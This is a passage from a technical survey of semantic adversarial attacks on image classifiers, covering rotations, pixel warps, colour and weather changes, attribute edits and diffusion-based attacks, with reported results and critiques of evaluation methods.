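| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

These networks are old (the ImageNet one is a ResNet-50), but the ranking of the attacks is still informative. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random setting. Trying ten random settings lowered it more than the gradient attack did on all three datasets.

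Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, the grid search reduced accuracy to 24.7% with rotations alone and 66.2% with shifts alone. On MNIST, combining the two reduced accuracy to 26.0%, compared with 71.0% for rotations alone and 89.8% for shifts alone.

The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on how many settings fool the classifier, which varies a lot between images. If a fifth of all settings work, ten random draws will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only one grid point in 775 works, ten draws from the grid will find it about 1% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few settings that fooled the classifier, but a sizeable minority were misclassified at 20% or more of all settings.

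Even the grid search can miss harmful settings between the ones it tests, because its angles are 2 degrees apart and, on ImageNet, its shifts are 12 pixels apart. The accuracies in the last column are therefore upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Why the gradient search gets stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss on individual images against rotation angle and shift. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the plots have many separate peaks, most of them low. On MNIST, they have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where an attack has no gradient to follow. A classifier can also misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again.

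With additive perturbations, by contrast, the peaks that PGD reaches are all about equally high, so it hardly matters which one it finds. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of settings explains the difference. A search over three settings has far fewer ways out of a low peak than a search over 3,072 pixel values, which stops only where no combination of changes raises the loss further. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

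Withstanding a gradient attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust to rotation. One ImageNet network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, had an accuracy of 65.96% on unaltered images and 66.05% under the gradient attack, but only 32.90% under the grid search.

### Black corners and lost edges

Rotating a photograph leaves black corners and pushes part of the picture out of the frame, and either could confuse the classifier. To test the effect of the lost content, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame. A grid search over rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content is not the main cause.

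For the corners, they filled the empty space with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead of black. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 5.4% under the grid with mirrored corners and 8.1% with black ones, so the attack doesn't depend on black corners. (The paper's main results give 2.8% for what appears to be the same black-corner test, without explaining the difference, so it is safer to compare figures only within this control.)

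However, part of what the networks learned about rotation was specific to how the corners were filled. A network trained on rotated images with black corners kept 59.9% accuracy when the attack also used black corners, but only 40.6% when it used mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored corners kept 54.0% against mirrored corners and 41.5% against black ones.

### Rotating images against networks trained on pixel noise

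Adversarial training on L-infinity perturbations gives almost no protection against these attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 6.0% accuracy under the grid, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, it kept only 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Most of that weakness came from shifts. Moving the digit by up to 3 pixels reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 34.1%, while the ordinary network kept 89.8%.

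Engstrom and colleagues also ran PGD on top of random or grid-searched rotations and shifts. The combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone. They conclude that robustness to pixel noise and robustness to rotation are largely separate properties, and that a defender must address each separately. Their defenses, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts and taking a majority vote over several rotated copies of the image, recover much of the lost accuracy.

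### Moving every pixel separately

A rotation moves all pixels by one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let each pixel move on its own, as long as neighbours move together. Their attack, stAdv, gives every pixel $i$ of the new image a small arrow $(\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$ that points to the place in the original from which the pixel takes its value. That place usually falls between grid points, so the value is a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels:

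$$x'_i = \sum_{q} x_q \,\big(1 - |u_i + \Delta u_i - u_q|\big)\big(1 - |v_i + \Delta v_i - v_q|\big).$$

If an arrow points 0.3 of a pixel to the right, the new value is 70% of the old pixel's value plus 30% of its right-hand neighbour's. In a smooth area this changes almost nothing, but at a sharp edge between black and white it changes the value by 0.3, nearly ten times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. This helps explain why the arrows stAdv finds are largest along the outlines of objects.

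The attacker picks a wrong class and minimises

$$L_{adv} + \tau \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2},$$

where $L_{adv}$ is the amount by which the score of the chosen class trails the highest other score, and $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$. The second term penalises differences between neighbouring arrows, which is what makes a warp look lumpy. It does not penalise movement as such: if every arrow is the same, the whole image shifts and the penalty is zero. There is also no fixed limit on the warp, only the weight $\tau$. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) gives the version with a limit, in which the attacker maximises the loss over all arrow fields within a bounded set, just as PGD does with pixel changes.

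Gradient search works well for these warps. stAdv fooled three undefended MNIST networks on at least 99.95% of images and two CIFAR-10 networks on 99.6% and 98.8%. These results are consistent with the idea that gradient search fails on rotations because there are only three settings to adjust, since a warp of a 32 by 32 image has 2,048 arrow components. They are only weak evidence for it, because stAdv has no fixed limit on how far it can warp an image, while the rotation attack is limited to 30 degrees.

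Xiao, Zhu and colleagues tested whether people notice the warping by showing 93 crowd workers pairs of photographs, one original and one warped, side by side for two seconds. The workers picked the warped photograph as more realistic 47.0% of the time, with a margin of about two points, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The photographs came from an ImageNet-like dataset, and a sub-pixel warp is harder to see in these larger images than in a digit 28 pixels wide.

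Networks trained against PGD did worse on warped images than on additive ones. On CIFAR-10, stAdv fooled two such networks on 49.2% and 31.6% of images, while two additive attacks fooled them on between 13.9% and 22.8%. These additive rates look low, since the comparable network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54% of images under PGD. One possible reason is that the attacks targeted a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. Another is that the images were made against undefended networks and then tested on the defended ones; the paper's wording allows either reading. In the second case, attacking the defended networks directly would probably fool them more often than reported.

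Averaging each pixel with its neighbours also failed as a defence. It restored accuracy on warped CIFAR-10 images to between 45% and 50%, but the attackers regained a success rate of nearly 100% when they included the averaging step in their search.

### Distance along the surface of transformed images

One can also find how far an image must be transformed before the classifier's label changes, instead of searching a fixed range for the most harmful setting. This requires a single measure of distance for rotations, shifts and changes of size. Degrees and pixels can't be added together, and *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that the L2 distance between the original and transformed images is also unsuitable. Once an object on a plain background no longer overlaps its old position, the L2 distance stops growing, however much further the object moves or turns.

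Their solution is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from one image to the other that passes only through transformed versions of the same image. For a path $\gamma(t)$ through the settings, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, the length is

$$\ell(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\| \frac{d}{dt} T(x; \gamma(t)) \Big\|_2 \, dt.$$

This distance adds up many small L2 changes, each between two nearly identical images, so it keeps growing as long as the object keeps moving. Dividing it by the image's L2 norm makes it comparable between images. A classifier's invariance score is the shortest such distance that changes its prediction, averaged over many images.

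Manitest finds that distance by searching outward from the original image over a grid of transformation parameters, nearest first, and stopping at the first combination that changes the classifier's answer. The computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which limits the method to a handful. Fawzi and Frossard found that two classifiers with similar accuracy can have different invariance scores, and that deeper networks tend to score higher.

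Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with gradient steps so that they could test ImageNet networks. Their algorithm is called ManiFool. Let $g$ be the gap between the score of the current class and that of a rival, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every setting. Each step moves the settings in the direction

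$$-(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla_x g.$$

The factor $J^\top$ also appears in the latent attack of Lin and colleagues. The factor $(J^\top J)^{-1}$ makes the direction correspond to the same transformation whether angles are measured in degrees or radians. With $J^\top \nabla_x g$ alone, changing the unit would change the balance between rotation and shift. ManiFool applies a small transformation in the corrected direction, checks the classifier's prediction, and continues from the new image. It repeats the search for each of the most likely rival classes and keeps the shortest result.

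Engstrom and colleagues object that a geodesic score is harder to interpret than degrees and pixels, which is hard to dispute. They also object that a gradient-based method may end up far from the true minimum on such an uneven surface, but Kanbak and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. On 1,000 MNIST digits and four sets of transformations, ManiFool's average distances were only 1% to 9% longer than Manitest's. For rotations with shifts, ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per image and Manitest took 23.9. ManiFool may also get stuck less often than the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues because it has no range to stay within and tries several rival classes.

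Manitest is only a rough standard. In its published experiments, the angles it tests are 9 degrees apart, and the harmful angles don't form one continuous range. On ImageNet, where the loss is more uneven than on digits, Kanbak and colleagues used ManiFool alone. ManiFool's ImageNet scores are best read as upper limits on how far an image must be transformed to fool the classifier.

Kanbak and colleagues also scored the same networks on random transformations. The two scores were correlated but did not rank the networks in the same order. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 coped better with random transformations than the VGG networks did, but this advantage did not fully carry over to the worst case. Testing with random rotations therefore does not reliably identify the network that will do best against an attacker.

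### Random and worst-case changes in newer models

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that moving a picture down by one pixel could change a network's output up to 30% of the time. Newer classifiers are more stable, and Shifman and Weiss (2024) measured by how much in *Lost in Translation*. They measured both the chance that a random shift changes the answer and the share of images for which at least one allowed shift does. To shift an image, they cropped slightly different 224-pixel windows from a 256-pixel photograph, so that new scenery enters at one edge as old scenery leaves at the other. This is what happens when a camera turns slightly, and it leaves no black border.

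Two more recent studies make the same distinction for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of four, moving the columns pushed off one side to the other. They also rotated pictures by 30 degrees in each direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on newer models. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

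| Model | Change | Average over settings | At least one setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Shift, 9 pixels | 8.4 | 30.2 | Shifman and Weiss |
| ConvNeXt-L | Shift, 9 pixels | 3.7 | 14.4 | Shifman and Weiss |
| DINOv2 | Shift, 9 pixels | 4.1 | 15.8 | Shifman and Weiss |
| GPT-4o | Shift, up to 16 pixels | 8 | 19 | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Rotation, 30 degrees | 8 | 15 | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
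| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shift, up to 16 pixels | 7 | 17 | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rotation, 30 degrees | 8 | 16 | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Shift | 6.2 | 16.8 | Wani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Rotation | 12.2 | 16.6 | Wani and colleagues |

For shifts, the worst case is two to four times as bad as the average. The gap is smaller for rotations, but Rosenfeld and colleagues tried only two angles, and testing more could only raise the share of images that fail at least once. The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and the number of settings differ.

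Not every changed answer is a new mistake. In the tests on Qwen3-VL-2B, which answered 61.7% of the unaltered questions correctly, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. For rotations, the counts were 390 and 262. Average accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker can choose the setting and so benefits from every change from right to wrong. Some questions also depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, and a rotation can make a different answer reasonable. Hosted models like GPT-4o can also answer the same request differently on different occasions, so some of their changed answers may be unrelated to the image.

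Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers which survive every alteration are far more likely to be correct, so much of the instability is in questions that are hard for the model. But answers can also change when the model is not close to undecided. For example, a two-pixel shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and the probability of "yes" varied widely from one shift to the next. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models by now, but Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable, so size alone does not seem to fix the problem.

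Most other recent tests measure averages or fixed changes. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, scored 21 vision-language models on average accuracy and on how much their performance varied with an object's position, angle and size. A model can do well on both scores and still fail badly at a few positions, angles or sizes. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to label every pixel of a photograph and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting the picture with wrap-around left the overlap at 0.76, but a quarter turn reduced it to 0.46.

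Models may struggle with large rotations partly because they recognise the content before they check the geometry. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro on characters turned by 90 degrees. The model named a familiar "C" before it confirmed the rotation, but it cannot use this shortcut for characters from a script it knows less well. A reference picture showing a character at all four quarter turns led models to accept more true rotations, but also more false ones.

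Turning the object instead of the picture gives an attacker more options, because a new viewpoint reveals some parts and hides others. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for harmful three-dimensional changes starting from single photographs, and reproduced some of the results with real objects. Such a search can go too far if it picks a view from which a person might not recognise the object either. For example, *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which tested nine vision models, includes views of a painting that hide its structure.

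## Attacks that change colour, weather or visible attributes

A change of colour can be described with even fewer numbers than a rotation. Shifting every pixel in a photograph of a red car by the same amount around the colour wheel turns the car green or blue, but people still see a car. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used such shifts to attack classifiers. They reasoned that people identify objects more by shape than by colour, so a classifier should also cope with the wrong colours.

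### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel and runs from 0 to 1, with red at both ends. Saturation is colourfulness, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The attacker adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to its saturation, and leaves the value alone:

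$$x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S, 0, 1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V.$$

A hue shift of one third turns the red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into the green pixel (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). This changes two of the three values by 0.6 each, 19 times the usual L-infinity budget. Lowering the saturation by 0.25 as well gives the paler green (0.4, 0.8, 0.4).

Using only the classifier's predictions, the attacker guesses up to 1,000 combinations of hue and saturation shift and stops at the first that fools the classifier. Any hue shift is allowed from the first guess, but the range of saturation shifts starts at zero and widens with each guess, because large saturation shifts look unnatural.

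On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network of the time, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first guess, which changes only the hue, fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of the images. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong class, 35.4% of attempts succeeded, so an image could be misclassified as about three of the nine wrong classes on average.

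Keeping the value fixed is meant to preserve the object's shape, but it does not preserve how bright a colour looks. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, yet yellow looks much brighter. A hue shift of one half swaps the two, so a yellow object on a blue background keeps its outline but changes from light on dark to dark on light. The classifier's input therefore changes in apparent brightness as well as hue.

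### One colour map for every pixel

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, allow a much richer change of colour but keep the rule that pixels of the same colour must change together. Instead of a separate change for each pixel, a functional attack chooses one function $f$ and applies it everywhere:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)).$$

Their colour attack, ReColorAdv, defines $f$ on a grid of colours. The attacker chooses where each grid colour goes, and a colour between grid points goes to a weighted average of its neighbours' new colours. For example, if a single-channel grid has points at 0.50 and 0.54, and the attacker sends them to 0.58 and 0.60, every pixel at 0.51 goes to 0.585, because 0.51 is a quarter of the way between the two points. In a colour image the grid is three-dimensional, and the average is over the eight surrounding points.

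The attacker then minimises

$$L_{adv}(f, x) + \lambda \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in N(j)} \big\| (f(g_j) - g_j) - (f(g_k) - g_k) \big\|_2,$$

where $L_{adv}$ is the lead of the true class over its closest rival, or zero once the classifier is wrong, and $N(j)$ is the set of grid points next to $g_j$. The second term is the smoothness penalty of stAdv moved from positions to colours. It discourages sending two similar colours in different directions. There is also a hard limit on how far any colour may move: 0.1 per channel in red, green and blue, or 0.06 per dimension in CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different.

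On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9% when it changed colours in RGB space, and to 3.0% in CIELUV space. Converting images to grey before classification did not help: a network that did this had 88.3% accuracy on clean images and 4.1% under the CIELUV attack. The conversion keeps only lightness, so the attack can work by changing lightness alone, for instance by darkening reds and lightening blues.

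How far an attack can change colours seems to matter more than how well it searches. ReColorAdv uses gradients to set thousands of numbers, but a network trained on additive L-infinity attacks kept 50.6% accuracy against it. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 8.4% accuracy against an attack that guessed two numbers at random but could turn red into green. This comparison is rough because the two networks differ in design.

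Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that a functional change followed by an additive one can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, an attacker can darken a whole picture by a fifth and then slightly brighten a single pixel. Against a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, recolouring lowered accuracy by 25.2 points and additive noise lowered it by 30.8. Combining the two lowered it by 62.4 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate drops.

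### Keeping skin, sky and grass plausible

A colour map applied to the whole image treats walls and faces alike, although a wall can be almost any colour and a green face stands out at once. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) first runs a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with one of 150 kinds of region. It then treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive to colour changes and everything else as free to recolour.

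ColorFool works in Lab, a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. Channel $a$ runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and channel $b$ from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The attack keeps lightness fixed. It doesn't change the colours of people, and it can shift the colours of the free regions by any amount. For vegetation, it chooses a random shift that keeps every pixel's $a$ at or below zero and its $b$ at or above zero, so the plants stay between green and yellow. For sky and water, it keeps both channels at or below zero, between green and blue. The shifts start small and grow with each failed attempt.

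On ImageNet, ColorFool changed ResNet-50's answer on 91.7% of images. A version without the region rules managed 94.8%, so the rules cost the attacker only about three points. (These rates count changed answers, and a few of the changes could be corrections.)

The effect of the region rules on image quality is less clear. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues measured quality with NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. ColorFool's ImageNet pictures scored 5.24, slightly above the originals at 5.23. But the version without region rules, whose colours they call unrealistic, also scored 5.24. NIMA scores evidently do not drop when colours are unrealistic, so they are not evidence that ColorFool's colours look natural.

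*Natural Color Fool* (2022) replaces these hand-written ranges with a library of colour distributions. It also uses the gradients of a substitute classifier to refine the result, whereas ColorFool relies on random guesses.

### Choosing the worst fog or snow

Random fog and snow have been standard robustness tests since Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with synthetic weather, blur and noise at five levels of severity. The weather effects are generated independently of the classifier, so the benchmark measures average performance. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) let an attacker choose the weather. They made the programs that render the effects differentiable, so that gradients can flow from the classifier's loss back to the parameters of each effect.

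The fog attack adjusts the parameters of the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to generate cloud-like textures. The algorithm fills in a grid from coarse to fine, setting each new point to the average of its neighbours plus an offset. In ordinary synthetic fog the pattern is random, but the attack optimises it, so it can put thick fog over the parts of the image the classifier relies on.

The snow attack places its flakes at random but optimises their brightness and the direction they fall in. The Gabor attack covers the image with noise made of small striped patches and optimises properties such as the angle of the stripes. The elastic attack is a version of stAdv that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how far each pixel can move and a blur that keeps the warp smooth.

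The JPEG attack is the least "semantic" of the five. The JPEG format splits an image into small blocks and stores each block as a sum of wave patterns. The attack runs PGD on the strengths of those waves, with an L-infinity limit, then rounds them and converts them back into pixels. Because rounding has no useful gradient, the attack uses a smooth approximation of it.

Kang and colleagues report that random versions of their new effects barely affect classifiers, while optimised versions cause confident mistakes. Optimisation made the snowflakes fainter, so light optimised snow did more harm than heavy random snow. A classifier that passes a random weather test may therefore still have a serious weakness.

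A fair score has to cover several strengths, because a classifier can look safe against a weak attack and fail against a stronger one. For each attack $A$, Kang and colleagues measure accuracy at six strengths and compute

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}.$$

ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against a given attack achieves at a given strength, so a score of 100 means matching a network trained against that attack. An undefended ResNet-50 with 94.2% accuracy on clean images from 100 ImageNet classes scored 24.9 on elastic, 15.8 on fog, 11.9 on snow, 4.9 on Gabor and 1.8 on JPEG. The attacker had to produce a randomly chosen wrong answer, and these scores would probably be lower if any wrong answer counted.

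Researchers still use the suite. For example, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes the Gabor and snow attacks in its tests.

### Editing a face through a few controls

Some generative models have separate, labelled controls for attributes such as eyeglasses and age. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker adjust only those controls. The code for the rest of the face stays fixed, whereas a free search over latent codes can change anything the generator can draw.

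Their main tool is the Fader Network, an encoder and decoder trained on faces. During training, a second network tries to guess the attribute, say eyeglasses, from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The decoder must then take the attribute from a separate number $a$, which becomes the control. The attacker looks for controls $a$ such that

$$f(G(x, a)) \ne y,$$

where $G$ is the whole editing network. As in OM-PGD, the gradients come back through both networks, so the attacker needs full access to the classifier, but each step updates only $a$.

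Joshi and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. They edited 500 test photographs using Fader Networks with one or three controls, chains of three single-control Fader Networks, and AttGAN, another attribute editor. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on the edited faces, with the worst of ten random settings in the last column for comparison.

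| Editor | Controls | Optimised | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one control | Eyeglasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, one control | Age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Fader, one control | Nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Fader, three controls | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, three controls | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Fader, three controls | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0 | 87.0 |
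| Chain of three Faders | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| Chain of three Faders | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0 | 93.0 |
| AttGAN, five controls | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| AttGAN, six controls | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4 | 40.4 |

With the Fader Networks, optimising the attribute settings lowered accuracy far more than choosing them at random, the reverse of what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations. The high accuracy under random settings also suggests that the editor's reconstruction errors do not fool the classifier, which still labelled some faces correctly despite severe visual faults. Some of the controls, such as the moustache, are related to the label that the classifier predicts.

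Joshi and colleagues also claim that their attack beats PGD, which left the classifier with 26.2% accuracy, compared with 1.0% for their best edit. This comparison is doubtful because they gave PGD an L-infinity budget of 1.74, which is many times the customary one on any usual pixel scale and should be enough to fool almost any classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack, another additive method, reached 0% with the same budget, so PGD was probably run with poor settings.

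Qiu and colleagues proposed a related attack, SemanticAdv. According to Kang and colleagues, it makes adversarial images with StarGAN, a network that edits named attributes, and inherits the instability of such networks. A typical edit changes the hair colour in a portrait. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use the same name for the hue and saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran.

### Why fewer controls weaken the attack

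Attacks using Fader Networks with three controls reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1–3%, while those with a single control reduced it to 14–52%. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of directions in which the attacker can move. They tested this on a small network that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using artificial 100-pixel images made by adding noise to ten handwritten digits. The attacker could move each image only along $k$ fixed directions, and accuracy fell as $k$ grew.

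They also prove a bound for a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum $\langle w, x \rangle$. Let the two classes be round clouds of points with centres at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ and spread $\sigma$. If the attacker can move $x$ only along perpendicular directions $u_1, \ldots, u_k$, the weighted sum changes by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle w, u_j \rangle \langle u_j, \delta \rangle.$$

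There is one term for each direction, and the pixel budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of each term. The total therefore cannot exceed $k c \epsilon$, where $c$ depends on the directions and on $w$. As long as this is smaller than the distance $\langle w, \theta^* \rangle$ from the class centre to the decision boundary, the probability $\beta$ that the attacker can cause an error satisfies

$$\beta \le \exp\left( -\frac{(\langle w, \theta^* \rangle - k c \epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right).$$

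Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small contributions add up across $n$ pixels, and the same argument applies here to $k$ controls. It gives an upper bound, which limits the harm a few controls can do but does not prove that more controls do more harm. The bound covers only linear classifiers and straight-line changes.

The face results only partly follow the theory. Changing nose shape alone cut accuracy to 14.0%, but a chain of nose shape and two other controls cut it only to 18.0%. With AttGAN's five controls, the optimised attack left accuracy at 70.4%, while ten random guesses cut it to 32.8%, so the gradient search missed settings that random guessing found. The improvement when AttGAN gained a sixth control may therefore be due to a luckier search, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of adding controls.

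### Edits guided by text

Text can guide diffusion models, so the attacker is not limited to a fixed list of controls. In the mildest use, the text only helps preserve the image's content. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* uses a vision-language model to describe the photograph and gives that description to the diffusion model while attacking the latent.

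The text prompt can also steer the image towards the wrong class. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an attack designed to impersonate people to face recognition systems, extends to ordinary objects. The prompt describes the target class, for example "A photo of a Golden Retriever", and a map of the regions that matter to the classifier guides where the changes go. The attack aims to add subtle features of the target class while keeping the original layout. If it adds too many, the image may actually show a retriever, and the classifier would be right to label it as one.

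*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) optimises the text input itself. The diffusion model receives text as vectors, which the attacker can adjust using gradients until the generated X-ray fools the classifier. The adjusted vectors need not correspond to any sentence. Because such a change could easily add or remove signs of disease, clinicians in the study assess whether the altered X-rays still have the same clinical interpretation.

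*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes a diffusion counterpart to the Fader Network attack. The method optimises several attributes at once in the internal features of a trained diffusion model.

### Knowledge, controls and transfer

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the classifier | Numbers the attacker sets |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | Answers | 2 |
| ColorFool | Answers | 2 for each colour shift |
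| Attribute edits | Gradients | 1 to 6 |
| ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | Gradients | 49,152 |
| Elastic (224 by 224 pixels) | Gradients | 100,352 |

The attacker has less freedom than the larger parameter counts suggest. ReColorAdv's grid has more numbers than a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, but most grid colours do not occur in any one image, and the smoothness penalty discourages similar colours from changing in very different ways. The blur in the elastic attack has a similar effect. Even so, colour changes and warps of this kind are closer to an additive attack than to adjusting a single parameter.

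The two attacks that need only the classifier's answers also transfer well to other classifiers. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues made adversarial ImageNet images against ResNet-50 and tested them on ResNet-18. Hue and saturation shifts changed ResNet-18's answer on 54.0% of images and ColorFool on 34.8%, compared with 12.3% for BIM, a close relative of PGD, and 23.5% for a variant of BIM designed to transfer. The researchers suggest that gradient attacks overfit to the classifier they were made against, while random colour changes do not. The colour changes were also far larger than the additive ones, which could explain the difference too, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Size clearly plays some part, since the hue attack recolours the whole image and transfers better than ColorFool.

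### How natural the altered images look

Attackers justify large colour changes by saying that people will not notice anything wrong. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) tested this with 346 people. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, and this model classified all the real photographs correctly. Besides attacks described above, the study included cAdv, which recolours an image through a colourisation network, and two more diffusion attacks, AdvPP and ACA.

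| Attack | Success rate (%) | Rating of real images | Rating of altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible if the gap is at most 0.2, and no attack comes close to that. Natural Color Fool deceived the classifier most often but was the easiest for people to spot, while AdvPP was the least successful and the hardest to spot. The simple hue shift from 2018 looked more natural than DiffAttack. ACA often changed the scene so much that the result only vaguely resembled the original.

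Two features of the study make the attacks look worse than they might elsewhere. The raters knew that some images were altered and were looking for signs of it, unlike a person scrolling past a photograph. The robust classifier may also have forced the attacks to make bigger changes. That could be why people in the study by Shaar and colleagues mistook DiffAttack's images for originals 57% of the time. The classifier's robustness may also help explain why hue shifts succeeded on only 14.2% of images here, compared with 88.9% against an ordinary ResNet-50 in the ColorFool tests.

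Automatic scores are a poor substitute for the raters. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures of image quality into one ranking, Natural Color Fool came first and ACA last, almost the opposite of the raters' judgements. They also tested 15 measures that, like LPIPS, compare an altered image with its original. Even the best of these rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings, and for three of the six attacks the correlation was close to zero.

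## Whether an altered image keeps its true label

The raters in the study by Fazlija and colleagues judged whether images looked modified, not whether they still showed the same object. A lizard with bright red patches looks fake but is still a lizard. If an attack turns a picture of a church into a flawless picture of a tower, the attack has failed, because a classifier that labels it "tower" is right. An attack's success rate therefore measures the classifier's errors only to the extent that the altered images keep their true labels.

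### Defining the true label

Stutz and colleagues define the true label through the data. In their Definition 1, an altered version $\tilde{x}$ of an image with label $y$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \ne y.$$

Here $f(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's label for the image, and $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels. Suppose 60% of the people who write a certain shape mean a 5 and 40% mean a 6. The true label is then 5, and a classifier that outputs 6 is wrong, even though many people would make the same mistake.

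This definition works only for images that can occur. If the background of every digit in the data is pure black, a digit with faint noise in its background has probability zero, so $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is undefined even though a person can still read the digit.

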